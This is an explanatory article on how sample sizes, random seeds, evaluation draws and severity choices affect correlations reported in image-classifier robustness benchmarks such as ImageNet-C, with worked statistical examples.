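# Sample Size and Severity Levels in Robustness Benchmarks: How Far Reported Correlations Can Be Trusted

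## What robustness benchmarks measure and what their correlations claim

A robustness benchmark tests how well a machine-learning model performs under defined disturbances of its inputs or its environment. For example, an image classifier that correctly labels a clear photograph may fail when the photograph is noisy, blurred or dim, and a benchmark measures that failure. Researchers usually test several models under several kinds of disturbance. Many then ask whether models that do well on noisy images also do well on, say, blurred images or images that an attacker has altered. They normally report the answer as a correlation coefficient between the scores.

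Robustness structure is the pattern of which kinds of robustness rise and fall together across models. Claims about this structure guide decisions about which tests to run and which to leave out. These claims depend on a limited number of trained models, random draws during testing, and someone's choice of disturbances and their strengths.

### How ImageNet-C works

A common benchmark for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, the work of Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions to them. A corruption is a non-adversarial disturbance: it degrades the picture, but nobody has tailored it to fool a particular model. The 15 fall into four groups:

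- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. Each copy in TensorFlow's version of the dataset holds 50,000 images, so a full evaluation covers 3.75 million images.

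A short program produces each corruption, as an adapted copy of the code in the software package YAMLE shows. For Gaussian noise, the program rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds an independent random number from a normal distribution to each, and clips the results to that range. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.08 at severity 1, then 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. For contrast, the program moves every pixel towards the average colour of the image, keeping 40% of the original distance at severity 1 and 5% at severity 5. The set of strengths for a corruption is called its severity grid. The levels have no common unit across corruptions, so contrast at level 3 need not be as hard as noise at level 3.

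Nine of the 15 corruptions involve chance. The three noise corruptions draw random values for the pixels, frosted-glass blur shifts pixels by random offsets, and motion blur picks a random angle. Snow, fog and elastic distortion each start from a random field, and frost overlays a random crop from one of five frost pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich added this variation because real fog of a given thickness varies in appearance. The other six (defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression) always give the same output for a given image and severity level.

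Publishing the image files fixed all these draws, so every user who downloads ImageNet-C gets the same fog on the same photograph. In their instructions, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, the benchmark's authors strongly prefer the published files to corruptions that users compute afresh in memory, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent". This makes results from different laboratories comparable, but evaluating the same model again reproduces the first score and does not show how much another set of draws would have changed it.

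Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares these files with noise applied in memory, using two copies of the Inception v3 network, one with ordinary training and one with Gaussian noise added to its training images. With the noise applied in memory, the noise-trained network had a mean accuracy of 67.5% on Gaussian noise against 40.3% for the ordinary one, a lead of 27 points. On the published files the figures were 40.3% and 36.6%, a lead of under 4 points. At severity 5, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the published files. Compression that people can hardly see thus affected one model far more than the other, and such uneven effects can also alter a correlation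 across models. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) counts the in-memory and on-disk versions of a corruption as separate tests.

### Three ways to score the same model

Three scores are common, and they start from the same accuracies. The accuracy ratio divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones; Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define robustness to a corruption this way. The accuracy drop subtracts instead: clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the corruption error (CE), which compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick:

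CE = (sum of the model's error rates over the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates over the five severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to make results on hard and easy corruptions more comparable.

This example tests a hypothetical model on two of the corruptions. The model classifies 80% of clean images correctly. The AlexNet figures in the table are real and come from Hendrycks and Dietterich.

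| | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at severities 1 to 5 | 60, 52, 40, 24, 9% | 74, 72, 70, 66, 58% |
| Mean accuracy | 37% | 68% |
| Accuracy ratio | 37 ÷ 80 = 0.46 | 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85 |
| Accuracy drop | 80 − 37 = 43 points | 80 − 68 = 12 points |
| Model's mean error | 63% | 32% |
| AlexNet's mean error | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Corruption error | 63 ÷ 88.6 = 71.1% | 32 ÷ 56.5 = 56.6% |

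On a benchmark of only these two corruptions, the mCE would be 63.9%. A higher ratio indicates better robustness, while a higher drop or corruption error indicates worse robustness, so a study that correlates a ratio with a drop has to reverse the sign of one of them for a positive correlation to mean that they agree.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks as more robust. A classifier that gets better at recognising objects in general will make fewer errors on corrupted images too, so its mCE will improve even if corruption reduces its accuracy by as much as before. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing the model's result by AlexNet's. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, the mCE improved from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative mCE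 worsened from 100% to 105.0%.

If scores for two kinds of robustness both include general accuracy, they will tend to rise together across models for that reason alone. Using the accuracy drop does not fully solve the problem, because a model with low clean accuracy has little to lose. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, therefore compare drops only between models of similar clean accuracy.

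### What a correlation between two kinds of robustness means

Suppose that five models have accuracy ratios, in percent, of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 under noise, and that the same five models, in the same order, have 52, 50, 58, 56 and 64 under blur. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a model's two scores, x̄ and ȳ are their averages (50 and 56), and each sum runs over the five models. The numerator is 150 and the two sums under the root are 250 and 120, which gives r = 0.87. The coefficient always lies between −1 and 1. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' ranks, which are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for noise and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 for blur, and gives 0.80. It depends only on the order of the models, whereas Pearson's correlation also depends on the size of the gaps between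 their scores.

Among these five models, those that resist noise better tend to resist blur better. Adding 20 points to every blur score would leave both correlations unchanged, because they do not depend on the level of either score. They also do not establish that training a model to withstand noise would help it with blur, since a third property, such as size or general accuracy, could drive both. The correlations are also specific to these five models. If the last one had scored 44 under blur instead of 64, r would have been −0.29. Confidence intervals indicate how much a correlation could vary with another sample of models.

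### What researchers infer

A common inference from such correlations is that some tests are redundant. If every model that resists one kind of noise also resists the others, then three noise tests repeat one another. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tests models that handle both images and text, uses Gaussian noise as its only noise corruption, on the grounds that the different noises have very similar effects. Redundancy can also distort an average. In their paper on the overlapping score, Laugros and colleagues found that the noises, the blurs and pixelation overlap heavily in ImageNet-C, meaning that robustness to one goes with robustness to the others. Those eight corruptions make up more than half of the benchmark, so resistance to them has a disproportionate effect on the mean corruption error (mCE). DeepAugment, a training method that its designers had checked against ImageNet-C,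 lowered the mCE by 22 points on these eight and by 10 on the remaining seven.

They tested the overlap between corruptions A and B by training one network with A in its training images and an otherwise identical one with B. They then measured how much each improved on the other's corruption, relative to the improvement from training on that corruption directly. Compared with a plain correlation, this is stronger evidence that training for A helps with B, but weaker evidence that the two scores are correlated among models trained on neither.

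If robustness had only one dimension, a single number could rank models for every purpose. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) examined how many dimensions it has, using 39 models and a set of robustness measures. The analysis first removed from each measure whatever a straight-line fit to ordinary ImageNet accuracy could predict. It then looked for principal components, the weighted combinations of measures that account for most of the remaining variation. Only the first component accounted for clearly more variation than it did when the researchers shuffled each measure's values at random among the models. This supports at least one shared dimension beyond accuracy, but there may be a second that 39 models are too few to reveal.

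Other data suggest that robustness has several dimensions. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.80 with robustness to images from outside the training distribution, but at 0.01 with adversarial robustness, the resistance to small changes that an attacker computes to cause an error. The near-zero correlation may mean that the two are independent, or it may come from averaging over corruptions that behave in opposite ways. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found that training against attacks improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was about 55% with such training and 86% without it.

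The inference with the most money at stake is that a cheap test can replace an expensive one. Images with natural disturbances have to be found and labelled, whereas a program can corrupt existing labelled images for almost nothing. Laugros and colleagues therefore looked for sets of synthetic corruptions whose scores best track robustness on natural test sets. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that needs no data from the target. Across 27 models, its rank correlation with accuracy on ImageNet-C was 0.905, and for single corruptions it ranged from 0.756 for contrast to 0.929 for brightness. A high rank correlation is enough for choosing between models of the kind tested, but not for predicting the chosen model's accuracy.

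Tests that take less compute sometimes fail to predict the results of the larger tests they replace. In the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that corruption tests on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger images.

### Four things that a study samples

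Each of these correlations depends on four different samples, and a large sample of one kind does not make up for a small sample of another.

A recipe is the combination of architecture, training data and training settings that repeated training runs share. Laugros and colleagues computed correlations over 21 models, mixing architectures, sizes and training methods to represent the variety of classifiers in use. The number and variety of recipes limit how far a correlation extends to other kinds of model. A finding from 21 convolutional networks may not hold for a newer architecture, even if each network was measured precisely.

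A training run is one complete training from a recipe, with its own random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs of one recipe therefore produce different models. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) measured that spread by repeating training with 100 seeds for each version of a dataset. (It uses "robustness" to mean a narrow spread between seeds, not resistance to corruptions.) Most comparisons of many recipes train each one only once. Laugros and colleagues trained thirty networks for their overlap scores, one per corruption for each of two architectures. The two architectures' scores looked much alike, which is some reassurance that chance in training did not produce the pattern, but measuring how much any one score would change on retraining requires more than one run. Several runs are also needed to tell whether a result holds for the recipe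 or only for the particular trained model, and to study the correlation among runs of the same recipe, which may differ from the correlation between recipes, even in sign.

An evaluation draw is one random realisation of the test, such as a particular pattern of noise, a subset of test images or, for a robot, one episode of a task. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* ran ten trials per point for its measurements in Gaussian noise and plotted the standard deviation. More draws give a more precise score for a given trained model, which supports generalising from one test session to the next but not to models that have not been trained. The noise that remains in the scores lowers their reliability, which is the share of the variance that reflects true differences between models.

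The disturbance conditions are the corruption types and severities, which researchers almost never draw at random from a larger population. Laugros and colleagues started with 40 candidate corruptions and acknowledged that another list was possible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, uses only shot noise and Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C at severity 4, because accuracy fell consistently there. It omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Both reasons are sensible, but a different selection could give a different correlation. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), some correlations with accuracy under attack changed considerably as the attack grew stronger. The choice of conditions therefore limits how far results for the tested corruptions and severities can be generalized to corruption as a whole.

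The risk of confusing these samples is greatest when a study reports a large total. For example, testing one downloaded network on all 75 parts of ImageNet-C yields 75 scores from a single training run. The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must sample again to repeat the result, and it depends on the claim. If the claim is about what a training recipe produces, the unit is the training run, so the 75 scores count as one observation.

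## A design with five trainings and thirty evaluations, worked through

A constructed example shows how the number of training runs and the number of evaluation draws affect a correlation. A laboratory trains an image classifier five times from one recipe, changing only the random seed, and evaluates each trained network 30 times. For each evaluation, a program picks 70 test photographs at random, makes a noisy copy and a foggy copy of each, and records the network's accuracy on each set of copies. The resulting table has 150 rows, one per evaluation, each with a noise score and a fog score.

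Five is a realistic number of training runs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, note that every paper in an earlier review of deep reinforcement learning used five seeds or fewer. In their own example, they train each algorithm five times and score each run over its last 100 evaluation episodes.

Scores in the table vary for two reasons. First, the five networks have different true scores, where a network's true score is its average accuracy over infinitely many draws. The between-run variance, B, is the variance of these true scores. Second, each network's score changes from draw to draw. The evaluation variance, W, is the variance of one network's score across draws. The example assumes B = 4 and W = 36 for both noise and fog, so true scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a single draw adds an error with a standard deviation of 6 points.

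When a network with an accuracy near 50% classifies 70 photographs, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about six points (√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 70) = 0.06). For all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the same formula gives 0.2 points. Evaluation variance therefore matters most when tests are small, for example when each trial requires a robot to attempt a task.

### Three correlations from the same rows

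The laboratory can correlate noise scores with fog scores in three ways:

- **Over the five runs.** It averages each network's 30 noise scores and 30 fog scores, then correlates the five pairs of averages. The result indicates whether trainings that happen to produce a network good at noise also tend to produce one good at fog.
- **Over the 30 draws.** It takes one network and correlates its 30 pairs of scores. The result indicates whether sets of photographs that are easy for this network under noise are also easy under fog.
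- **Over all 150 rows.** It ignores which network produced which row. The result mixes the two relationships above, in proportions that depend on B and W.

These correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose that training runs that are more robust to noise tend to be less robust to fog, so that true noise and fog scores correlate at −0.8 across runs. Suppose also that photographs that are easy under noise tend to be easy under fog, so that the errors from the draws correlate at 0.5. The covariance is then −0.8 × 4 = −3.2 for true scores and 0.5 × 36 = 18 for draw errors.

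| Correlation over | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 run averages | (−3.2 + 18/30) ÷ (4 + 36/30) | −0.50 |
| 30 draws of one network | 18 ÷ 36 | 0.50 |
| All 150 rows | (−3.2 + 18) ÷ (4 + 36) | 0.37 |

The expected values are what a very large study would find, and a study with five runs could find a correlation far from −0.50. A researcher who used the 0.37 to judge the recipe would conclude that noise and fog robustness rise together across its training runs, when one actually falls as the other rises. Draws account for 90% of the variance in the rows, so the pooled correlation mostly reflects which photographs were drawn.

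Researchers who study automatic summaries face the same choice. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, examine how well automatic quality scores agree with human ones. Their system-level correlation is calculated after averaging each summarisation system's scores over all documents, like the correlation over five runs. Their summary-level correlation is calculated across systems for each document, then averaged over documents. They also mention earlier work that pooled all the summaries. Readers cannot tell what a reported correlation describes unless the paper states which kind it used.

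### The Fisher interval

The unit of replication for a claim about what the recipe produces is the training run, so the sample size n is 5. Suppose the correlation over the five run averages is r = 0.8. The usual confidence interval, named after R. A. Fisher, takes three steps to compute.

1. Transform the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal: z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]. For r = 0.8, z = 1.10.
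2. Compute the standard error, 1 ÷ √(n − 3), which is 0.71 for five runs. The 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or −0.29 to 2.48.
3. Transform both limits back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1). The interval for the correlation is −0.28 to 0.99.

Five runs with a correlation of 0.8 are thus compatible with a weak negative relationship and with an almost perfect positive one. More runs narrow the interval slowly:

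| Number of independent runs | 95% interval when r = 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 150 | 0.73 to 0.85 |

If the observed correlation is 0.8, the interval excludes zero only with at least seven runs. With five runs, the correlation would have to exceed 0.88.

The formula assumes that both scores follow a normal distribution, and five values are too few to check this. Deutsch and colleagues found that their own scores were not normally distributed. They also give a version for Spearman's rank correlation, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). Switching to ranks does not make up for a small sample, since a rank correlation of 0.8 from five runs has an interval of −0.46 to 0.99.

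### Why 150 rows are not 150 observations

A researcher who found a correlation of 0.8 over the rows and used n = 150 would report an interval of 0.73 to 0.85. This interval is much too narrow for a claim about the recipe, because using n = 150 treats the 30 tests of each network as tests of 30 separately trained networks.

Hurlbert (1984) named this kind of error in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. A researcher commits pseudoreplication by using a statistical test whose error term does not fit the hypothesis, for instance by counting several samples from one plot of land as several plots. Of the 101 field studies in his survey that used inferential statistics, 48 contained this error.

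One of Hurlbert's invented examples has four plots of voles, two under each of two treatments. Males made up 63% and 56% of the voles in the plots under one treatment, and 60% and 43% under the other. Pooling the animals gives 61% against 44%, a statistically significant difference. But the plot with 43% males supplied 227 of the 303 animals, and the other three plots had similar percentages. Averaging by plot gives 59.5% against 51.5%, with two plots per treatment.

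Another example shows how taking more samples can make false positives more common. A field has two halves with 52 and 50 beetles per square metre, and a researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. With 3 samples from each half, a test at the 5% level wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time. With 30 samples the rate is 16%, and with 300 it is 88%, because the test becomes more likely to detect the small difference that existed before the spraying. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Likewise, when one network from each of two recipes is compared, almost any accidental difference between the two networks will be significant given enough test images.

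*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a laboratory rat, and the algorithm that produces such agents to the rat's subspecies. Sending one rat through a maze 30 times measures that rat well but cannot show how much rats differ.

How much the wrong n distorts a correlation test depends on B and W. Suppose that noise and fog scores are unrelated, both across runs and across draws. With B = 4 and W = 36, a test that treats the 150 rows as independent would find a significant correlation in about 8% of studies instead of 5%. With B = 36 and W = 4, the rate would be about 75%. When evaluation is precise, the 30 rows from one network are nearly identical, so the table holds little more than five observations. When evaluation is noisy, the rows are closer to independent, but their correlation mainly reflects variation across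 draws.

Schank disputes Hurlbert's diagnosis in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, arguing that the concern rests on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomisation and statistical independence. Dependent rows are no reason to discard data, since a statistical model with a separate term for each run can use all 150, but it still has only five runs from which to estimate how runs vary. Hurlbert recommends taking several samples per unit because they make each unit's measurement more precise. He adds that they do not increase the degrees of freedom for testing a treatment, and that averaging them into one value per unit is usually the simplest and safest analysis.

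### Reliability and attenuation

Averaging over draws reduces the evaluation noise in each network's score. If K is the number of draws per run, the error in a network's average has a variance of W/K, and the averages of different networks vary by B + W/K in total. The share that comes from true differences, the reliability, is therefore:

reliability = B ÷ (B + W/K)

Reliability determines how far noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Suppose for now that the laboratory picks separate photographs for the noise test and the fog test, so that their errors are independent. Independent errors add nothing, on average, to the covariance between the two sets of scores, but they do increase the variance of each. The correlation divides the covariance by the two standard deviations, so it shrinks:

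expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for noise × reliability for fog)

This shrinking is called attenuation. In the example, both scores have the same reliability, so the square root equals that reliability. With a true correlation of 0.8, the results are:

| Draws per run (K) | Reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ÷ (4 + 36) = 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 4 ÷ (4 + 7.2) = 0.36 | 0.29 |
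| 30 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1.2) = 0.77 | 0.62 |

These figures hold for many runs; with only five, the average correlation would typically be a few hundredths lower. A study with one draw per run would probably report that noise and fog robustness are independent, even though they are closely related. A near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the study reports the reliability of its scores.

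Dividing the observed correlation of 0.62 by the same square root, 0.77, reverses the attenuation and gives about 0.8. This method goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. According to the PMC Lab, a group that studies personality, his 1904 paper *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* set out correlation, reliability and this correction in simple terms. Spearman (1910) defended the correction against opposition, arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently someone measured the two things. In the example, two laboratories using the same recipe would expect different correlations, 0.29 with 5 draws per run and 0.62 with 30. Without a correction, they might believe they had found different robustness structures.

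The correction also has limits. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker cites Muchinsky's warnings that corrected correlations are not suited to hypothesis tests and that the correction does not replace precise measurement. The laboratory also has to estimate the reliability itself, which is difficult with five runs.

Both W and B can be estimated from the table. The variance of the 30 scores within a run, averaged over the five runs, estimates W. The variance of the five run averages estimates B + W/K, so subtracting the estimate of W/K gives an estimate of B. If the estimates were exact, W would be 36 and the variance of the run averages would be 5.2, so B would be 5.2 − 36/30 = 4.

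The least certain part of this calculation is the variance, because it is estimated from only five averages. If the averages are normally distributed, four times their estimated variance divided by the true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, 95% of which lies between 0.484 and 11.14. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is therefore √(4 ÷ 11.14) = 0.60 to √(4 ÷ 0.484) = 2.87 times the estimate. Here the estimate is √5.2 = 2.3 points, so the interval is 1.4 to 6.6 points. With 30 runs, the interval would be 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate.

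Even if W is known exactly, this leaves the reliability anywhere between 0.36 and 0.97. Dividing the observed 0.62 by 0.97 gives 0.64, but dividing by 0.36 gives 1.7, which is impossible for a correlation. In about 8% of such studies, the five averages would vary by less than W/K and the estimate of B would be negative. Split-half correlations (discussed under certified networks) also estimate reliability, but they too depend on the number of runs.

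### When both scores share the same draws

In the laboratory's original design, each evaluation uses the same 70 photographs for noise and for fog. A network that happens to get easy photographs will then score well on both tests. The errors no longer cancel in the covariance, and the expected correlation over run averages becomes:

(covariance of true scores + covariance of draw errors ÷ K) ÷ (B + W/K)

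Suppose the true noise and fog scores are unrelated across runs and the draw errors correlate at 0.5, as before. The formula gives a correlation of 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45 for one draw per run, 0.32 for five and 0.12 for 30. Shared draws can thus create a correlation between unrelated scores, whereas independent errors can only weaken an existing correlation.

When the true correlation is positive, noise in the scores lowers the observed correlation and shared draws raise it. With a true correlation of 0.8 and draw errors that correlate at 0.5, the expected result of a study with one draw per run is 0.53, compared with 0.08 if it had used separate photographs. If the draw errors correlated at 0.9, the expected result would be 0.89, which is higher than the true value. Correcting for attenuation in these cases would make the error larger, because the correction assumes independent errors.

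A simple remedy is to use different photographs for the two tests. If the laboratory has already run the evaluations, it can take each network's noise score from 15 of its draws and its fog score from the other 15. This lowers the reliability from 0.77 to 0.63, but the remaining bias is ordinary attenuation.

### Runs or draws: how to spend the budget

If every evaluation uses fresh photographs, the average noise score over n runs with K draws each has a standard error of √[(B + W/K) ÷ n]. The next table compares three ways to allocate 150 evaluations. The last column gives an estimate of how often a 95% Fisher interval would exclude zero if the true correlation between noise and fog were 0.8 and the two tests had independent errors.

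| Runs × draws | Standard error of the mean | Expected correlation | Interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 30 | 1.02 points | 0.62 | 17% of studies |
| 10 × 15 | 0.80 points | 0.50 | 31% |
| 30 × 5 | 0.61 points | 0.29 | 33% |

When the total number of evaluations is fixed, more runs are always better for estimating the mean, because each new run reduces the effect of both B and W, while an extra draw from an existing run reduces only the effect of W. For the correlation, going from 10 runs to 30 hardly helps, because each run's score becomes so noisy that attenuation cancels most of the gain. With 30 runs and 30 draws each, the confidence interval for the correlation would exclude zero in about 96% of studies, but this design requires 900 evaluations.

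The table also leaves out the computing time needed for training. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds. They report that each initial training took about 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips. Adapting each model to its test tasks, including a search for good settings and five repetitions, took about 208 hours on ordinary graphics processors and 8 on TPUs. When training takes so much longer than testing, it makes sense to test each trained model many times.

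Suppose that one training costs T and one evaluation costs E. A budget of C then pays for n = C ÷ (T + KE) runs, and the variance of the mean is:

(B + W/K) × (T + KE) ÷ C = (BT + WE + BEK + WT/K) ÷ C

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on K. BEK grows with K and WT/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √[(W ÷ B) × (T ÷ E)]

In the example, W ÷ B is 9. If one training takes as much compute as 100 evaluations, the best K is √900 = 30. On this measure, 5 × 30 is a sensible design because it takes as much compute as 650 evaluations, against 1,150 for 10 × 15 and 3,150 for 30 × 5. If a training took only as much compute as one evaluation, the best K would be 3.

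The exact value of K matters little. With the same budget of 650, using 15 or 60 draws per run would raise the standard error by only about 4%, ignoring that the number of runs must be whole. This tolerance is useful because a laboratory with five runs can hardly know B.

The formula sets only the number of draws per run. C does not appear in it, so the number of runs depends on the budget, and the formula does not show that five are enough for a correlation. Five runs may estimate an average accuracy well enough for some purposes, with a standard error of one point, but the Fisher interval for a correlation depends on √(n − 3), which is only 1.4 for five runs. Endless testing of the same five networks would remove all the attenuation, but the interval would still exclude zero in only about 34% of studies. To reach 80% with 30 draws per run, the laboratory would need about 19 runs and a budget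 of 2,470 evaluations.

The best K is also different for a correlation, because evaluation noise affects both scores. For detecting a weak correlation with many runs, the best K maximizes the squared reliability divided by the compute per run. In this example, that is about 47 draws per run. The change in K is modest compared with the nearly fourfold increase in the number of runs needed.

A study with few runs can produce a false positive even when it uses the right unit of analysis. In one example, Colas and colleagues compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms on a simulated running task, with five seeds each. They correctly treated each run as one observation, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, even though the two algorithms had the same performance.

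### When every network faces the same draws

So far, every evaluation has used fresh photographs. The laboratory could instead pick 30 sets of photographs once and test all five networks on each set. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The published ImageNet-C files have the same effect, because everyone who uses them tests on the same images.

In a crossed design, the evaluation variance splits into two parts. Some sets of photographs are harder for all five networks, and D is the variance of this common difficulty. A set may also be unusually hard for one network, and I is the variance of these deviations. Suppose D = 27 and I = 9, which add up to the earlier W of 36.

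Common difficulty (D) raises or lowers all five networks' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how they compare. Only I reduces the reliability, which is B ÷ (B + I/K). Common difficulty does affect the average accuracy, whose variance is B/n + D/K + I/(nK). If the 30 sets of photographs are hard, every network scores lower, and training more networks does not correct this.

| 5 runs, 30 draws per run | Fresh draws for each run | Same draws for all runs |
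|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Expected correlation (true value 0.8, independent errors) | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Standard error of the mean | 1.02 points | 1.33 points |

A crossed design is therefore better for comparing or correlating networks, and fresh draws are better for estimating average accuracy. The crossed design also reduces the problem of using the same photographs in the noise and fog tests. A set that is easy for all the networks under both disturbances no longer affects the correlation over runs, though deviations specific to one network can still inflate it. The correlations over draws and over all 150 rows still include the differences in difficulty that all the networks share.

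### Resampling runs and draws

The bootstrap is a way to compute a confidence interval without assuming a normal distribution. It draws new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each one. For a crossed table, one version of the bootstrap resamples in both directions:

1. Pick five runs at random from the five, allowing repeats.
2. Separately, pick 30 draws at random from the 30, again allowing repeats.
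3. Average the noise and fog scores of each chosen run over the chosen draws, and correlate the five pairs.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the correlations.

Resampling only the draws treats the five networks as fixed, so the interval applies to these networks on new photographs. Resampling only the training runs gives an interval for new networks on these photographs. A claim about new networks on new photographs requires resampling both.

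Sellam and colleagues developed this two-way bootstrap for average performance and called it the Multi-Bootstrap. They compared two ways to reduce gender bias in BERT, with 25 training runs for each, using a test that covers 60 occupations. The p-value for the difference in bias was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations, and 0.132 when they resampled both. When each training run has its own set of repetitions, they recommend averaging the repetitions within each run and resampling the runs.

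Deutsch and colleagues tested several confidence intervals on real data. They repeatedly split a dataset in half, with different systems and documents in each half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the system-level correlation from the other. Each half had 8 systems and 50 documents in one dataset, and 29 systems and 24 documents in another.

| Method | 8 systems, 50 documents | 29 systems, 24 documents |
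|---|---|---|
| Resampling documents only | 70% | 58% |
| Resampling systems only | 81% | 76% |
| Resampling both | 98% | 82% |
| Fisher interval | 87% | 72% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the target and recommend resampling both systems and documents. That target is probably too high, because the correlation from the other half has its own sampling error. If the two halves are equally precise and their errors are independent and roughly normal, a correct 95% interval would contain the other half's result only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, resampling both worked well with 29 systems but gave intervals that were too wide with 8, where the Fisher interval came closer. Resampling only the documents gave coverage well below 83% in both cases.

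More test material can make the weakest of these intervals look more convincing. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) computed automatic scores for the same systems on the whole test set instead of only on the documents that people had judged, which narrowed the intervals from resampling documents. This makes the estimates more precise for those systems but does not enlarge the sample of systems.

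With five runs, the bootstrap can draw only 126 different samples of five, counting repeats but ignoring order. A typical sample contains only three or four different runs. About 10% contain exactly two, and the correlation is then exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points.

Each of the ten possible pairs of runs accounts for about 1% of the picks, and a 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. The upper limit is therefore 1 if the network with the better noise score also has the better fog score in at least three pairs, and the lower limit is −1 if it has the worse fog score in at least three.

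For an average, the bootstrap has the opposite problem, and its interval is too narrow. When most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs, the bootstrap interval from five runs is a little under two thirds as wide as the standard t-interval, which allows for the small sample. The guarantee that Sellam and colleagues prove for their method applies when the numbers of seeds and test examples are both large. With their 25 runs, a resample contains 16 different runs on average.

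## Retraining one image classifier with many random seeds

The between-run variance in the five-run example was assumed, but several researchers have measured such variance by training the same image classifier dozens, hundreds or thousands of times with different random seeds. The variance depends heavily on the test. Networks trained with the same recipe usually have almost equal accuracy on ordinary photographs but can differ by several percentage points on corrupted ones.

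### Equal on clean images, unequal on corrupted ones

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. To find out whether such models also do equally well on harder data, they tested the 50 models on ImageNet-C at severity 5 and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

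They did the same with BiT, a larger network, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 times. All 30 runs started from the same weights, pre-trained on a much bigger image collection, so they could differ only through randomness in fine-tuning. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
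| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
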